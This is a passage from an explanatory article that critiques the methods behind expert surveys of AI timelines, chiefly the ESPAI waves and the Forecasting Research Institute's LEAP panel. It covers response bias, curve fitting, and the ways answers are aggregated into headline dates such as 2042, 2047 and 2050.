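The analysts removed 472 of the 2,052 respondents (23%) because AI Impacts had invited them by mistake, which left 1,580. The response rate among the intended researchers may still have been 10% or higher, because many of the people who didn't reply may also have been invited by mistake.

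The move from 2047 to 2042 is harder to interpret than the earlier one because it is smaller, the response rate had fallen by a third, and there were fewer respondents. Still, it is in the same direction as the previous shift, and a change of venues can't be the cause because the venues were the same as in 2023. The expected wait for HLMI roughly halved in two and a half years, from 37 years in mid-2022 to 18 years at the end of 2024.

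The 2024 survey results took a long time to come out. When AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked an online forum for recent surveys, Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied in July 2025 that they should be out soon. According to Portfolio, they appeared in September 2026, when the answers were about 21 months old.

That is a long delay in a field where assessments go out of date within months. Grace and colleagues give an example from the year of the survey. In April 2024, the AI Index, an annual report on progress in the field, rated AI below humans at competition-level mathematics. Three months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

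The 2042 date therefore reflects what researchers thought in December 2024. If it had kept moving five years earlier every fourteen months, they would have said around 2034 or 2035 by the time the report came out. Nobody has measured this, and two shifts in the same direction are a poor basis for extrapolation.

The only newer poll, by Cybernews in October 2026, can't fill the gap. Playtech reports that 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five. In total, 66% thought AGI had already arrived or expected it by 2031. But the poll defined AGI as a much easier milestone than HLMI, so an ESPAI respondent could agree with this majority and still expect HLMI in 2042. The sample was also small and included people who had only contributed to preprints, which don't have to pass peer review.

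The survey also probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks so too, because these companies have been publishing less at the six venues. AI Impacts finds people through their publications, so it can't invite researchers whose employers keep their work secret.

Including these people would probably make the date earlier, though the evidence is thin. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth, in which AI automates its own development and progress accelerates sharply. The sample was small, and the interviews weren't about the date of HLMI. Company researchers see unreleased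 systems, so they may know something academics don't, but they also have a financial interest in believing their work is about to succeed.

### Who replies

In 2023, AI Impacts tested whether payment would persuade more people to take part. It offered a pilot group of 5% of the addresses $50, or an equal donation to charity, for a survey that took a median of about 16 minutes, and offered another 5% nothing. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. Reminders helped too. In 2022, the response rate rose from 8–9% to about 17% after several reminders, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the survey's methods.

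Paying people to respond can make a sample less biased as well as larger, because $50 may attract someone with no interest in the future of AI. It probably works less well on people with high salaries. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who hadn't replied. The largest difference was that industry researchers were 61% as common among the respondents. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person on the list.

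Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. They tended to expect less extreme outcomes from HLMI, whether good or bad. But only about one in ten people in either group was a woman, so the overall results would have changed very little if women and men had responded at the same rate.

As in 2016, the invitation vaguely described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It linked to earlier waves and named some of the researchers and their institutions, so it wasn't completely neutral. Grace tried different combinations of logos and affiliations in 2022 and saw no systematic effect on the response rate, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment. In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey, and 492 of them (15%) left without answering anything, having seen at most three pages of questions.

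The clearest link between a respondent's background and their HLMI date is the region where they took their first degree. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 44 years sooner than those who had studied in North America. The gap was 11 years in 2023, but that figure compares the Asian group with everyone else combined, including those who studied in Europe and other regions. The 2016 groups were also much smaller than those of 2023, when the Asian group alone gave 624 HLMI answers, so some of the 44-year gap may have been chance. Still, researchers educated in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those educated in North America in all three waves from 2016 to 2023.

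Nobody has established why the regional groups differ. The survey groups people by where they studied as undergraduates, so someone who studied in Beijing and now works in California belongs to the Asian group. The difference might therefore come less from where people work now than from attitudes to technology they acquired early, or from which students choose AI in each region.

People from Asia were also less likely to reply, at 84% of the average rate, which makes the overall HLMI date slightly too late. They made up 624 of the 1,609 respondents whose region Grace and colleagues report, or 39%. If everyone had replied at the same rate, their share would have been about 0.39 / 0.84, or 46%. Because their date is 11 years earlier, those extra seven percentage points would move the combined date earlier by about 0.07 × 11, or a little less than a year.

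### Is a 15% response rate too low?

Nonresponse would be a more serious problem if people who ignored the invitation had different opinions for reasons unrelated to region, gender or career. Suppose respondents gave HLMI an average 50% chance of arriving by 2047, but the 85% who didn't reply would have given it 40%. The average for everyone would be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40%, or 41.5%. With a response rate this low, the overall average depends mainly on the unknown opinions of people who didn't reply.

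A reader called lilly commented on Grace's summary of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). Lilly suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI were less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently.

AI Impacts replies that the response rate is normal for a survey of this size. It cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median rate of 26% but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and others had 53% more respondents than the 2023 ESPAI, but a response rate of only 4%. AI Impacts criticises that survey for apparently excluding 20% of its completed questionnaires. This criticism looks less fair now that the 2024 ESPAI has excluded 23% of its own replies, though for a clear reason.

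By these comparisons, 15% is a respectable response rate, but the sample could still be biased. AI Impacts has better evidence against lilly's suspicion. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 73% in 2022, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Only 10.3% had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about it little or very little, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, the same as among all respondents.

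That is a strong reply to the idea that worried researchers produced the 5% figure, but it doesn't settle whether the mix of respondents skewed the HLMI dates, because a person can expect HLMI soon without worrying about it. The best evidence on the dates is that only 7.6% of respondents had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts for the subject can't have made up much of the sample. Still, people who had thought about it less might have replied because they found AI progress exciting.

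Some people do skip the survey because of their opinions. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common this is. Grace says non-response bias is hard to eliminate and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ. This would be the most useful addition to the next wave, because it would reveal the opinions of people who normally ignore the survey, not just their gender or number of citations.

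Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Even a 100% response rate would not correct this, because someone who thought AI was a dead end would probably have gone into another field, and AI Impacts would not have invited them to take its survey.

### Experts in AI, but not in forecasting

Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents aren't forecasting experts. They note that specialists in other fields have often forecast badly, and that the respondents disagreed so much that most of them must be far from the truth.

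AI Impacts defends the survey by arguing that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology is already betting on how it will develop, and may as well hear from people who know how AI works. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and thinks they are often a better reason to study a question urgently than to act on the exact numbers. This is a reasonable defence of running the survey, but it does little to justify quoting 2042 as if it were a measurement.

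Grace and colleagues also point out that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate. This works best when people make different mistakes that cancel out. AI researchers read many of the same papers and all saw the launch of ChatGPT. If the launch led them to expect HLMI too soon, or if their earlier dates were too late, most of them were probably wrong in the same direction, and inviting another 20,000 authors wouldn't correct the average.

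## Computing one date from many answers

The 2023 wave produced 1,714 usable sets of answers about HLMI, and analysts can average them in several reasonable ways. The choice of method has little effect on the year when the combined curve reaches 50%. It has a much larger effect on the 20% and 80% dates, and for FAOL it can move the 80% date by centuries.

### From three points to a curve

Grace and colleagues first removed answers that made no sense. They discarded 555 in which the probability fell over time, which is impossible when the question is whether something will have happened by a given year. They dropped another 117 in which the probabilities added up to 100%, from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere and had probably divided 100% among the three periods. If someone typed "2033" where the question asked for a number of years, they changed it to 10. Across all the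 milestones, they excluded at most about 8% of 17,793 answers, most often because an answer was incomplete.

Each remaining answer gives three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The analysts then looked for a smooth curve that passed close to all three. They chose it from a family called the gamma distributions, in which the probability that the event has happened within *t* years is:

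F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with the integral running from 0 to t/θ

The number *k* sets the shape of the curve. If *k* is 1 or less, the event is most likely to happen at the start, and if *k* is more than 1, the likelihood rises to a later peak. The number θ stretches or compresses the curve in time. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%.

If a respondent gave the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the software searches for the *k* and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

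(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. The fitted curve therefore often differs from the person's answers.

### Beyond the last question

The curve also extends past the dates in the questionnaire, to years for which the respondent gave no estimates. According to Adamczewski, the median answers to the fixed-years question about FAOL in 2023 were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. If one person gave exactly these answers, a gamma curve with *k* = 2 and θ = 94 years would fit them almost perfectly and reach 50% after 158 years, in 2181.

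Other standard curves fit the 2% and the 10% just as well. A Weibull curve through those two points reaches 50% after about 142 years, and a lognormal curve after about 229. This person wasn't asked about any year after 2073, so the 87-year difference comes entirely from the choice of formula.

At least 15% of the people who were asked this question gave FAOL a 0% chance within fifty years. Their answers hardly restrict the curve, because any curve that stays near zero until 2073 fits them, whether it rises in the 22nd century or in the year 10,000.

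Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so it can't represent the belief that something may never happen. In 2022 the analysts replaced "never" with the latest year that any other respondent gave, and in 2023 they replaced it with 100 million years. They report that using another very large number would not have changed the 2023 results. This is plausible, because a curve that rises 100 million years from now is practically zero for the next few centuries.

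The replacement works less well for someone who is only partly doubtful. Suppose a person gives a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 100, but says the chance will never reach 90%. The best-fitting gamma curve passes through the first two points and keeps rising, so it reaches 90% after about 300 years and makes eventual arrival nearly certain. At 100 million years the curve is at 100% instead of 90%, but this error adds only 0.1², or 0.01, to the sum of squares.

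Few people in the fixed-probabilities half seem to have typed "never" about HLMI. Adamczewski gives a median wait of 50 years for a 90% chance but a mean of 457,000 years. Four answers of 100 million years among the 875 people in that half would produce almost exactly that mean. A far larger share, one in six, chose "never" for the same probability in Müller and Bostrom's survey, probably in large part because it offered a box for that answer.

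### Averaging curves instead of dates

Once every respondent has a curve, the analysts average the curves' heights at each year. If the HLMI curves average 50% in 2047, then 2047 is the headline date.

The simplest gamma curve is the exponential, with *k* = 1, where the chance of the event happening in the next year, if it hasn't happened yet, is always the same. If its median is *m* years, the probability that the event has happened by year *t* is 1 − 2^(−t/m). Suppose that an optimist's curve has a median of 10 years and a sceptic's has a median of 100. Their average curve reaches 50% when:

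2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/100) = 1

The solution is about 26 years. Averaging their two medians instead gives 55 years.

| Chance that the event has happened | Optimist | Sceptic | Average curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 years | 15 years | 2.9 years |
| 50% | 10 years | 100 years | 26 years |
| 90% | 33 years | 332 years | 232 years |

Neither the optimist nor the sceptic believes the answer is 26 or 55 years. The optimist gives the event an 84% chance within 26 years and the sceptic gives it 16%, so both would object to being told that "experts think it's an even chance". By year 55, the optimist is 98% sure that the event will have happened and the sceptic only 32%.

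The average curve is still useful to someone who trusts both people equally. If each has a 50% chance of being right, the probability of the event within 26 years is 50%. The average also reflects their disagreement by spreading the probability over a long period. Its early part depends mostly on the optimist's forecast, and its late part almost entirely on the sceptic's.

A few extreme answers can also distort an average of dates. The mean raw answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, and about three "never" answers would be enough to produce that figure. When analysts average probabilities instead, one person among 774 can change the result for any year by at most 0.13 percentage points.

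A small change in probability can move a date by many years where the curve is nearly flat. In Adamczewski's calculation with the original method, the FAOL curve takes 733 years to climb from 50% to 80%, an average of about 24 years per percentage point. The HLMI curve averages about two years per percentage point over the same range.

### How much the choice of curve matters

AI Impacts published Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers in December 2024. Ben Weinstein-Raun, a co-author of the original paper, recommended it in a short AI Impacts post, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which also announced open-source code for trying other methods. The original analysis had required running a set of files by hand in an undocumented order.

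Adamczewski found that some of the individual gamma curves fitted badly. When a curve couldn't match all three points, it tended to match two and miss the third. In the worst examples he shows, the missed point was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, or odds of 9 to 1, but the fitted curve implied odds of about 7,000 to 1.

He blames the sum of squares, which treats a move from 90% to almost 100% like a move from 50% to 60%. He prefers the log loss, which the software also tries to make as small as possible:

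−Σ [pᵢ log F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − F(tᵢ))]

The log loss heavily penalises a curve that implies near-certainty when the respondent wasn't nearly certain. He estimates that the old method fitted more than 15% of the answers he examined extremely poorly, and the log loss avoided the worst of these fits.

He also tried Weibull and generalised gamma curves, as well as "flexible distributions" that he had designed to pass through all three points exactly. The mathematics of the flexible distributions is proprietary, and producing new ones requires a paid service. The fitted curves are in the public code, so anyone can check the results, but they can't check exactly how the service produces the curves.

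None of these changes had much effect on the combined forecast. Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why, but suggests it may be because most of the original fits were acceptable. Another reason may be that averaging probabilities has the same weakness as the sum of squares. If one person's curve wrongly shows 99.99% instead of 90%, the average of a thousand curves changes by only about 0.01 percentage points.

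This is good evidence that the headline dates aren't an artifact of the gamma curve. It is weaker evidence about dates after 2100, where every family of curves extrapolates from the same few points.

### The mean or the median

The method for combining the curves matters much more. For each year, Adamczewski takes the curves' median height instead of their average, so half the respondents give a higher probability and half a lower one.

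To see the difference, suppose a third person, whose curve has a median of 30 years, joins the optimist and the sceptic. The table shows what happens if the sceptic's median then rises from 100 years to 1,000.

| Method | 50% date, sceptic at 100 | 50% date, sceptic at 1,000 | 80% date, sceptic at 100 | 80% date, sceptic at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the curves | 28 years | 36 years | 100 years | 737 years |
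| Median of the curves | 30 years | 30 years | 70 years | 70 years |
| Average of the dates | 47 years | 347 years | 108 years | 805 years |

The sceptic's change of mind does not change the median. It moves the average curve's 50% date only a little, but its 80% date by more than six centuries. The 2843 date for an 80% chance of FAOL arises in the same way. In the real data, Adamczewski finds that most respondents' curves for FAOL are close to 100% by 2500, while a large minority's remain low and hold the average down.

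For every milestone he plots, the median curve starts below the average curve and ends above it, so it gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones, which makes the group look more certain about the timing.

Adamczewski uses the median, but he calls the average a reasonable choice and rates his confidence that the median improves on it as "very low". He chose the median because it gives the same curve whether one takes the median of the probabilities at each year or of the years at each probability.

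The median is a fair summary of what a typical researcher thinks, though the median curve may not match any one person's view, because different people can be in the middle in different years. The average is better for deciding how to prepare, because it gives weight to the minority who expect AI very soon or not for centuries, and they might be right.

He considered a third method that gives extreme answers more weight. It converts each probability into odds, takes the geometric mean (for two people, the square root of the product) and converts the result back into a probability. If two people give 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric method gives about 3.2%. If the lower answer falls to 0.1%, the ordinary average drops only to 5.05%, but the geometric method gives 1.0%.

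That sensitivity makes the method unusable for this survey, because a single 0% makes the combined probability zero, a single 100% makes it one, and many respondents gave such answers. Capping the answers, for example by treating everything below 1% as 1%, avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on the cap. To get roughly the same curve as the ordinary average, Adamczewski had to treat everything below 10% as 10% and everything above 90% as 90%. He finds this odd in a survey that explicitly asked when the chance would reach 10% and 90%.

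### Showing how much the experts disagree

The original graphs put a narrow band around the combined curve, labelled a 95% confidence interval. Analysts calculate the band by taking many random samples from the respondents and seeing how much the average changes. It shows how precisely the survey measured the average, and it shrinks as more people reply, even if they disagree as much as before. Grace and colleagues warn about this in their caption and plot a random selection of individual curves.

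Adamczewski worries that casual readers could still mistake the band for the range of expert opinion. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph, so he instead shades the middle half of the curves at each year, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters. He is most confident about this change, and it is hard to argue against.

The raw answers varied widely. Among people who gave years for a 50% chance of HLMI in 2023, the 15th percentile was 7 years and the 85th was 50. For FAOL, the figures were 20 and 200 years. Among those who instead gave the chance of HLMI within 40 years, the 15th percentile was 10% and the 85th was 95%. A reader who sees only "2047" can't tell that some respondents thought HLMI almost certain by 2063 and others thought it very unlikely.

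Some of this spread comes from the questions rather than from disagreement among respondents. Adamczewski concedes that expert opinion could be called unstable instead of divided, because the answers depend so much on wording. For FAOL in 2080 and 2100, he finds one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near 100%. These clusters could reflect a real split among researchers, but they might also come partly from the two question formats. The data are public, so this could be checked by plotting the answers to each format separately.

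### One range for two questions

The most controversial change is that Adamczewski combines HLMI and FAOL into a single forecast by pooling the curves from both questions before taking the median. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI, so he draws repeatedly from the FAOL answers until both questions have equal weight. This stops the HLMI answers from dominating, but it adds no new information about FAOL.

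| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2110 date for a 50% chance of FAOL is from Adamczewski's table, while the published paper gives 2116.

The pooled 80% date is earlier than the 80% date for either question. Pooling alone can't cause this, because a mixture of two average curves must lie between them. On the average curves, HLMI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2110 and FAOL has a 50% chance, so an equal mixture would have a 65% chance by then and would reach 80% later. The mixture would also pass 20% before 2047. The fairly narrow range of 2048 to 2103 is therefore largely due to using the median, the choice Adamczewski is least confident in.

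The range also doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. The middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for automation by 2103. As a one-sentence summary, Adamczewski suggests that experts think full automation "is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". The combined curve leaves a 40% chance that the date falls outside that range, though the summary is easy to misread as a near-guarantee.

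His main argument for pooling is that people will quote one date whatever the researchers do, and will choose the one that suits them. He checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Seven mentioned HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is tiny, but the pattern fits the way the 2047 date has spread.

One objection to pooling the answers is that HLMI and FAOL may be different events. If half of a group forecast when a city would open its first metro line, and the other half forecast when it would finish the whole network, pooling their answers would not give a date for either event. The 2073 date has the same problem if "task" and "occupation" mean different things to respondents.

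Adamczewski replies that science often combines measurements that are only partly alike, and that the original analysis already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ greatly. But those two formats ask about exactly the same event, so a consistent person would have to give the same curve in both. A consistent person could give different curves for HLMI and FAOL, because their definitions differ. The pooled forecast also mixes conditional and unconditional probabilities, because only the HLMI respondents had to assume that science would continue undisturbed.

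Still, the definitions are so similar that most of the gap probably comes from how the survey leads up to each question. If so, both groups were trying to date roughly the same thing, and a pooled forecast is a fairer summary than 2047 alone. Publishing it next to the two separate forecasts would show readers how much depends on the wording, and Adamczewski agrees that the separate results should remain available. Portfolio's account of the 2024 wave, almost two years after the reanalysis, still gives separate dates for tasks and occupations but no pooled date.

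## Forecasting panels and the year 2050

The ESPAI surveys thousands of researchers, but each wave goes to a new list of authors, so it can show individual changes of mind only among people who answered more than one wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is smaller, but it collects forecasts from the same people every month. It began in June 2025 and should run for at least three years. In spring 2026, the median expert on the panel gave 2050 as the date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100.

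### The same people every month

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) sought the people policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI, not only those who publish at AI conferences. In the first three monthly surveys, the panel included 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The institute also recruited about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run for the US intelligence agencies.

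The experts' professions made little difference to their early forecasts. The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reports 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, of which 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. The similarity is surprising because economists have a reputation for doubting rapid AI progress and company employees have one for expecting it. But the comparisons covered topics such as test scores and the use of AI at work, not the arrival of AGI.

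Non-response was a problem even among prominent people. The institute's four lists of experts contained about 4,000 names, and about 280 of those people (7%) completed at least one survey, a lower share than in any ESPAI wave. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of the initial list. Employees of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of the list. Weighting the answers to correct for this barely changed the results, but weighting can't correct for any differences in opinion between the company employees who replied and their colleagues who didn't.

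Experts receive about $167 for each survey, which has only five or six questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on it, nearly three times as long as the median respondent spent on the 2023 ESPAI, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. LEAP panelists must also explain their forecasts in writing, and they interpret the same events very differently. One panelist saw nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release to justify expecting rapid progress by 2030, while another called the progress of the past three years "qualitatively immense".

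The institute also offers prizes for accuracy, so most questions come with detailed rules for deciding what happened. It scores probabilities with the Brier score. If a panelist gives an event the probability *r*, the score is (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and *r*² if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A panelist who believes the chance is 70% can therefore expect a score of:

0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r²

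A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely gets the lowest expected Brier score, 0.21, by reporting 70%. Exaggerating to 90% would raise it to 0.25, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 in time to be useful, but the institute hopes to find out who is accurate about the next few years and see what those people expect in the long run. No one knows whether skill at short-term forecasts carries over to AGI.

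Asking the same people a question again can show whether they have changed their minds. When the institute repeated a question about AI's impact on society after nine months, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, so newcomers could not have caused the change in their answers. Sarma and colleagues think this approach may help separate real changes of opinion from noise. But a panel can lose members. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second months, and by another 4% in the third.

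### How many panelists will say "rapid"?

One question in the first survey, in summer 2025, caused a dispute about what LEAP had measured. The institute described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, all of which concerned feasibility rather than adoption. A capability counted only if it was reliable and cost no more than a human professional's salary for the same working time.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
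|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person eight hours | Almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer can do better |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but few original solutions | Fast improvements, with human assistants | Years of work in days, weeks or months |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher could release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
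| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any American home, as fast as most people | Do the same anywhere in the world, and repair the plumbing |

Experts predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for progress by then. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. In the original report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario. They contrasted this with the claims of company leaders who expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

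Yarrow Bouchard, a member of an online forum, noticed that the experts had predicted a share of votes, not a probability. Similarly, a pollster who expects a party to win 23% of the vote isn't giving it a 23% chance of winning the election. The blogger titotal described the problem in detail in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share she should expect is:

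0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

So her answer would be 36%, even though she believes the chance is 23%. This assumes that the institute penalises the square of her error, as titotal says it does. If it penalised the size of the error instead of its square, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely outcome. Few people would work this out during a survey.

The same calculation can recover a panelist's probability from her answer. A panelist who answered 23% and had the same opinion of her colleagues would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. Another who gave the same answer, but expected 60% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happened and nobody to choose it otherwise, would believe the chance was about 38%. The answer equals the probability only in special cases, such as when a panelist expects everyone to judge correctly.

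The reported figure probably mixes different kinds of answers. The question and its scenarios took up more than three pages, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it as a request for a probability. The report seems to contain a mistake too. A footnote described the question as asking for the probability that panelists would choose each scenario, which matched neither the question panelists were given nor the main text. As titotal says, nobody knows which question the respondents thought they were answering, so correcting the report can't fix the data.

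### The institute's reply

On 25 November 2025, the institute changed the launch post to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario. But it defended asking about the panel's future opinion, because votes can be counted. It argued that a forecast of "rapid progress" could not be scored objectively, since people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress has been rapid.

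Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, gave titotal a second reason for asking panelists to predict their colleagues' answers. He imagined a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. If the researchers ask Bob what his colleagues will say, they get a useful prediction that they can reward for accuracy. titotal replied that one question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone might answer 50% because they think rapid progress is as likely as not, or because they think the panelists choose at random.

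Karger also argued that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that this question had little effect on them. titotal accepted this. Still, only a handful of the 18 questions concerned AI progress in general, and this one came closest to what most readers want to know. Murphy and colleagues write that they can't directly compare the company leaders' claims with LEAP's questions. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight* nevertheless presented the report as showing that superintelligent AI would take much longer than companies promise.

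A simple solution, which titotal recommends, is to ask panelists directly for the probability of each scenario and then ask separately how the panel will vote. The direct answer couldn't earn a prize because nobody can score it, but LEAP already includes some questions with that limitation.

Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option. One piece of evidence was that forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, expected a reliable general household robot in mid-2032, while the slow scenario has robots loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030. The comparison isn't exact, because the Metaculus question has stricter conditions. Panelists also had instructions to choose the scenario that fitted best overall, so someone who expected hardly any progress could still choose "slow". That makes the 28% harder to interpret, since it covers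 everything from the scenario as written to no progress at all.

The scenario is also more ambitious in some fields than in others. In METR's tests in May 2026, an Anthropic model succeeded 80% of the time at software tasks that take people about three hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. AI doing half of all eight-hour freelance jobs by 2030 no longer seems very ambitious, though the scenario's dishwasher task may still be.

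The Forecasting Research Institute has continued to use levels of AI progress by 2030 as conditions for other forecasts. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, for example, panelists estimate future deaths from disease separately for slow and rapid progress. Combining such estimates into a single forecast requires the probability of each scenario, which readers can't get from the 2025 answers.

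### AGI by majority vote

The institute asked about AGI in LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. It then asked what year they would expect this to happen, if it does.

The definition required a commercially available AI system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (one better than nine in ten colleagues) in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that surpassed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would not qualify if it were only an average translator. The human standard was fixed at 2025 performance, so the test doesn't get harder if professionals improve with the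 help of AI.

A footnote to the announcement defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best person is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority of tasks" allows failure in a few whole occupations, so a system could meet either definition without meeting the other. Panelists presumably answered the fuller version.

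The median expert gave an 80% probability that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming that happens, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The range from 2039 to 2065 shows a typical expert's uncertainty, not disagreement among the experts.

The announcement *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives no earlier answers to the AGI question. The update in its title concerns AI's impact on society. The 2050 date therefore can't show whether the panel's expectations for AGI have changed, but later answers can be compared with it.

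This question avoids the mistake in the 2030 question because its answer is a probability, not a share of votes. It still combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel, but the effect on the 80% figure is probably small. Suppose a panelist thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving. She expects a majority of the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it arrives, and to announce it wrongly 20% of the time if it doesn't. Her answer would be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20%, or 76%.

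The effect on the date could be larger. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, about a fifth of researchers thought AGI already existed, while most did not. If experts disagree like this for years, a majority might not agree that AGI exists until long after the first system meets the definition. Panelists who expected such a delay would have given a later year than the year they expect AGI to arrive. Someone would also have to run a comparable panel in 2050, decades after LEAP is due to end.

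### The chance that it never arrives

The year 2050 is a conditional forecast, and the condition is that AGI arrives before 2100. For one person who gives all of the experts' median answers, the chance of arrival by a year *t* is:

P(by *t*) = P(before 2100) × P(by *t*, if before 2100)

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
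| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

This person thinks AGI by 2050 is less likely than not. Her overall chance reaches 50% when her conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. If the conditional chance rises at a roughly steady rate between those years, her unconditional date is 2057 or 2058. Someone who gave less than a 50% chance of AGI before 2100 would have no unconditional date this century, but could still answer "2050" to the conditional question.

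The median of 80% and the median of 2050 may come from different people, so together they may not describe anyone on the panel. Multiplying two medians also doesn't necessarily give the median of the products. In the table below, two panels of three people have the same medians.

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A, Ann | 80% | 30% | 24% |
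| Panel A, Ben | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Panel A, Cara | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| *Panel A, median* | *80%* | *50%* | *24%* |
| Panel B, Dev | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Panel B, Eva | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| Panel B, Finn | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| *Panel B, median* | *80%* | *50%* | *48%* |

Multiplying the medians gives 40% for both panels, but the true medians are 24% and 48%. The shortcut would be exact if ranking panelists by how sure they were that AGI would arrive gave the same order as ranking them by how soon they expected it. Real panelists probably come fairly close to that, because someone who sees few obstacles has reason to think AGI is both likely and near. So 40% is a reasonable guess for the panel, but the institute could calculate the correct figure by multiplying each person's answers together and then taking the median.

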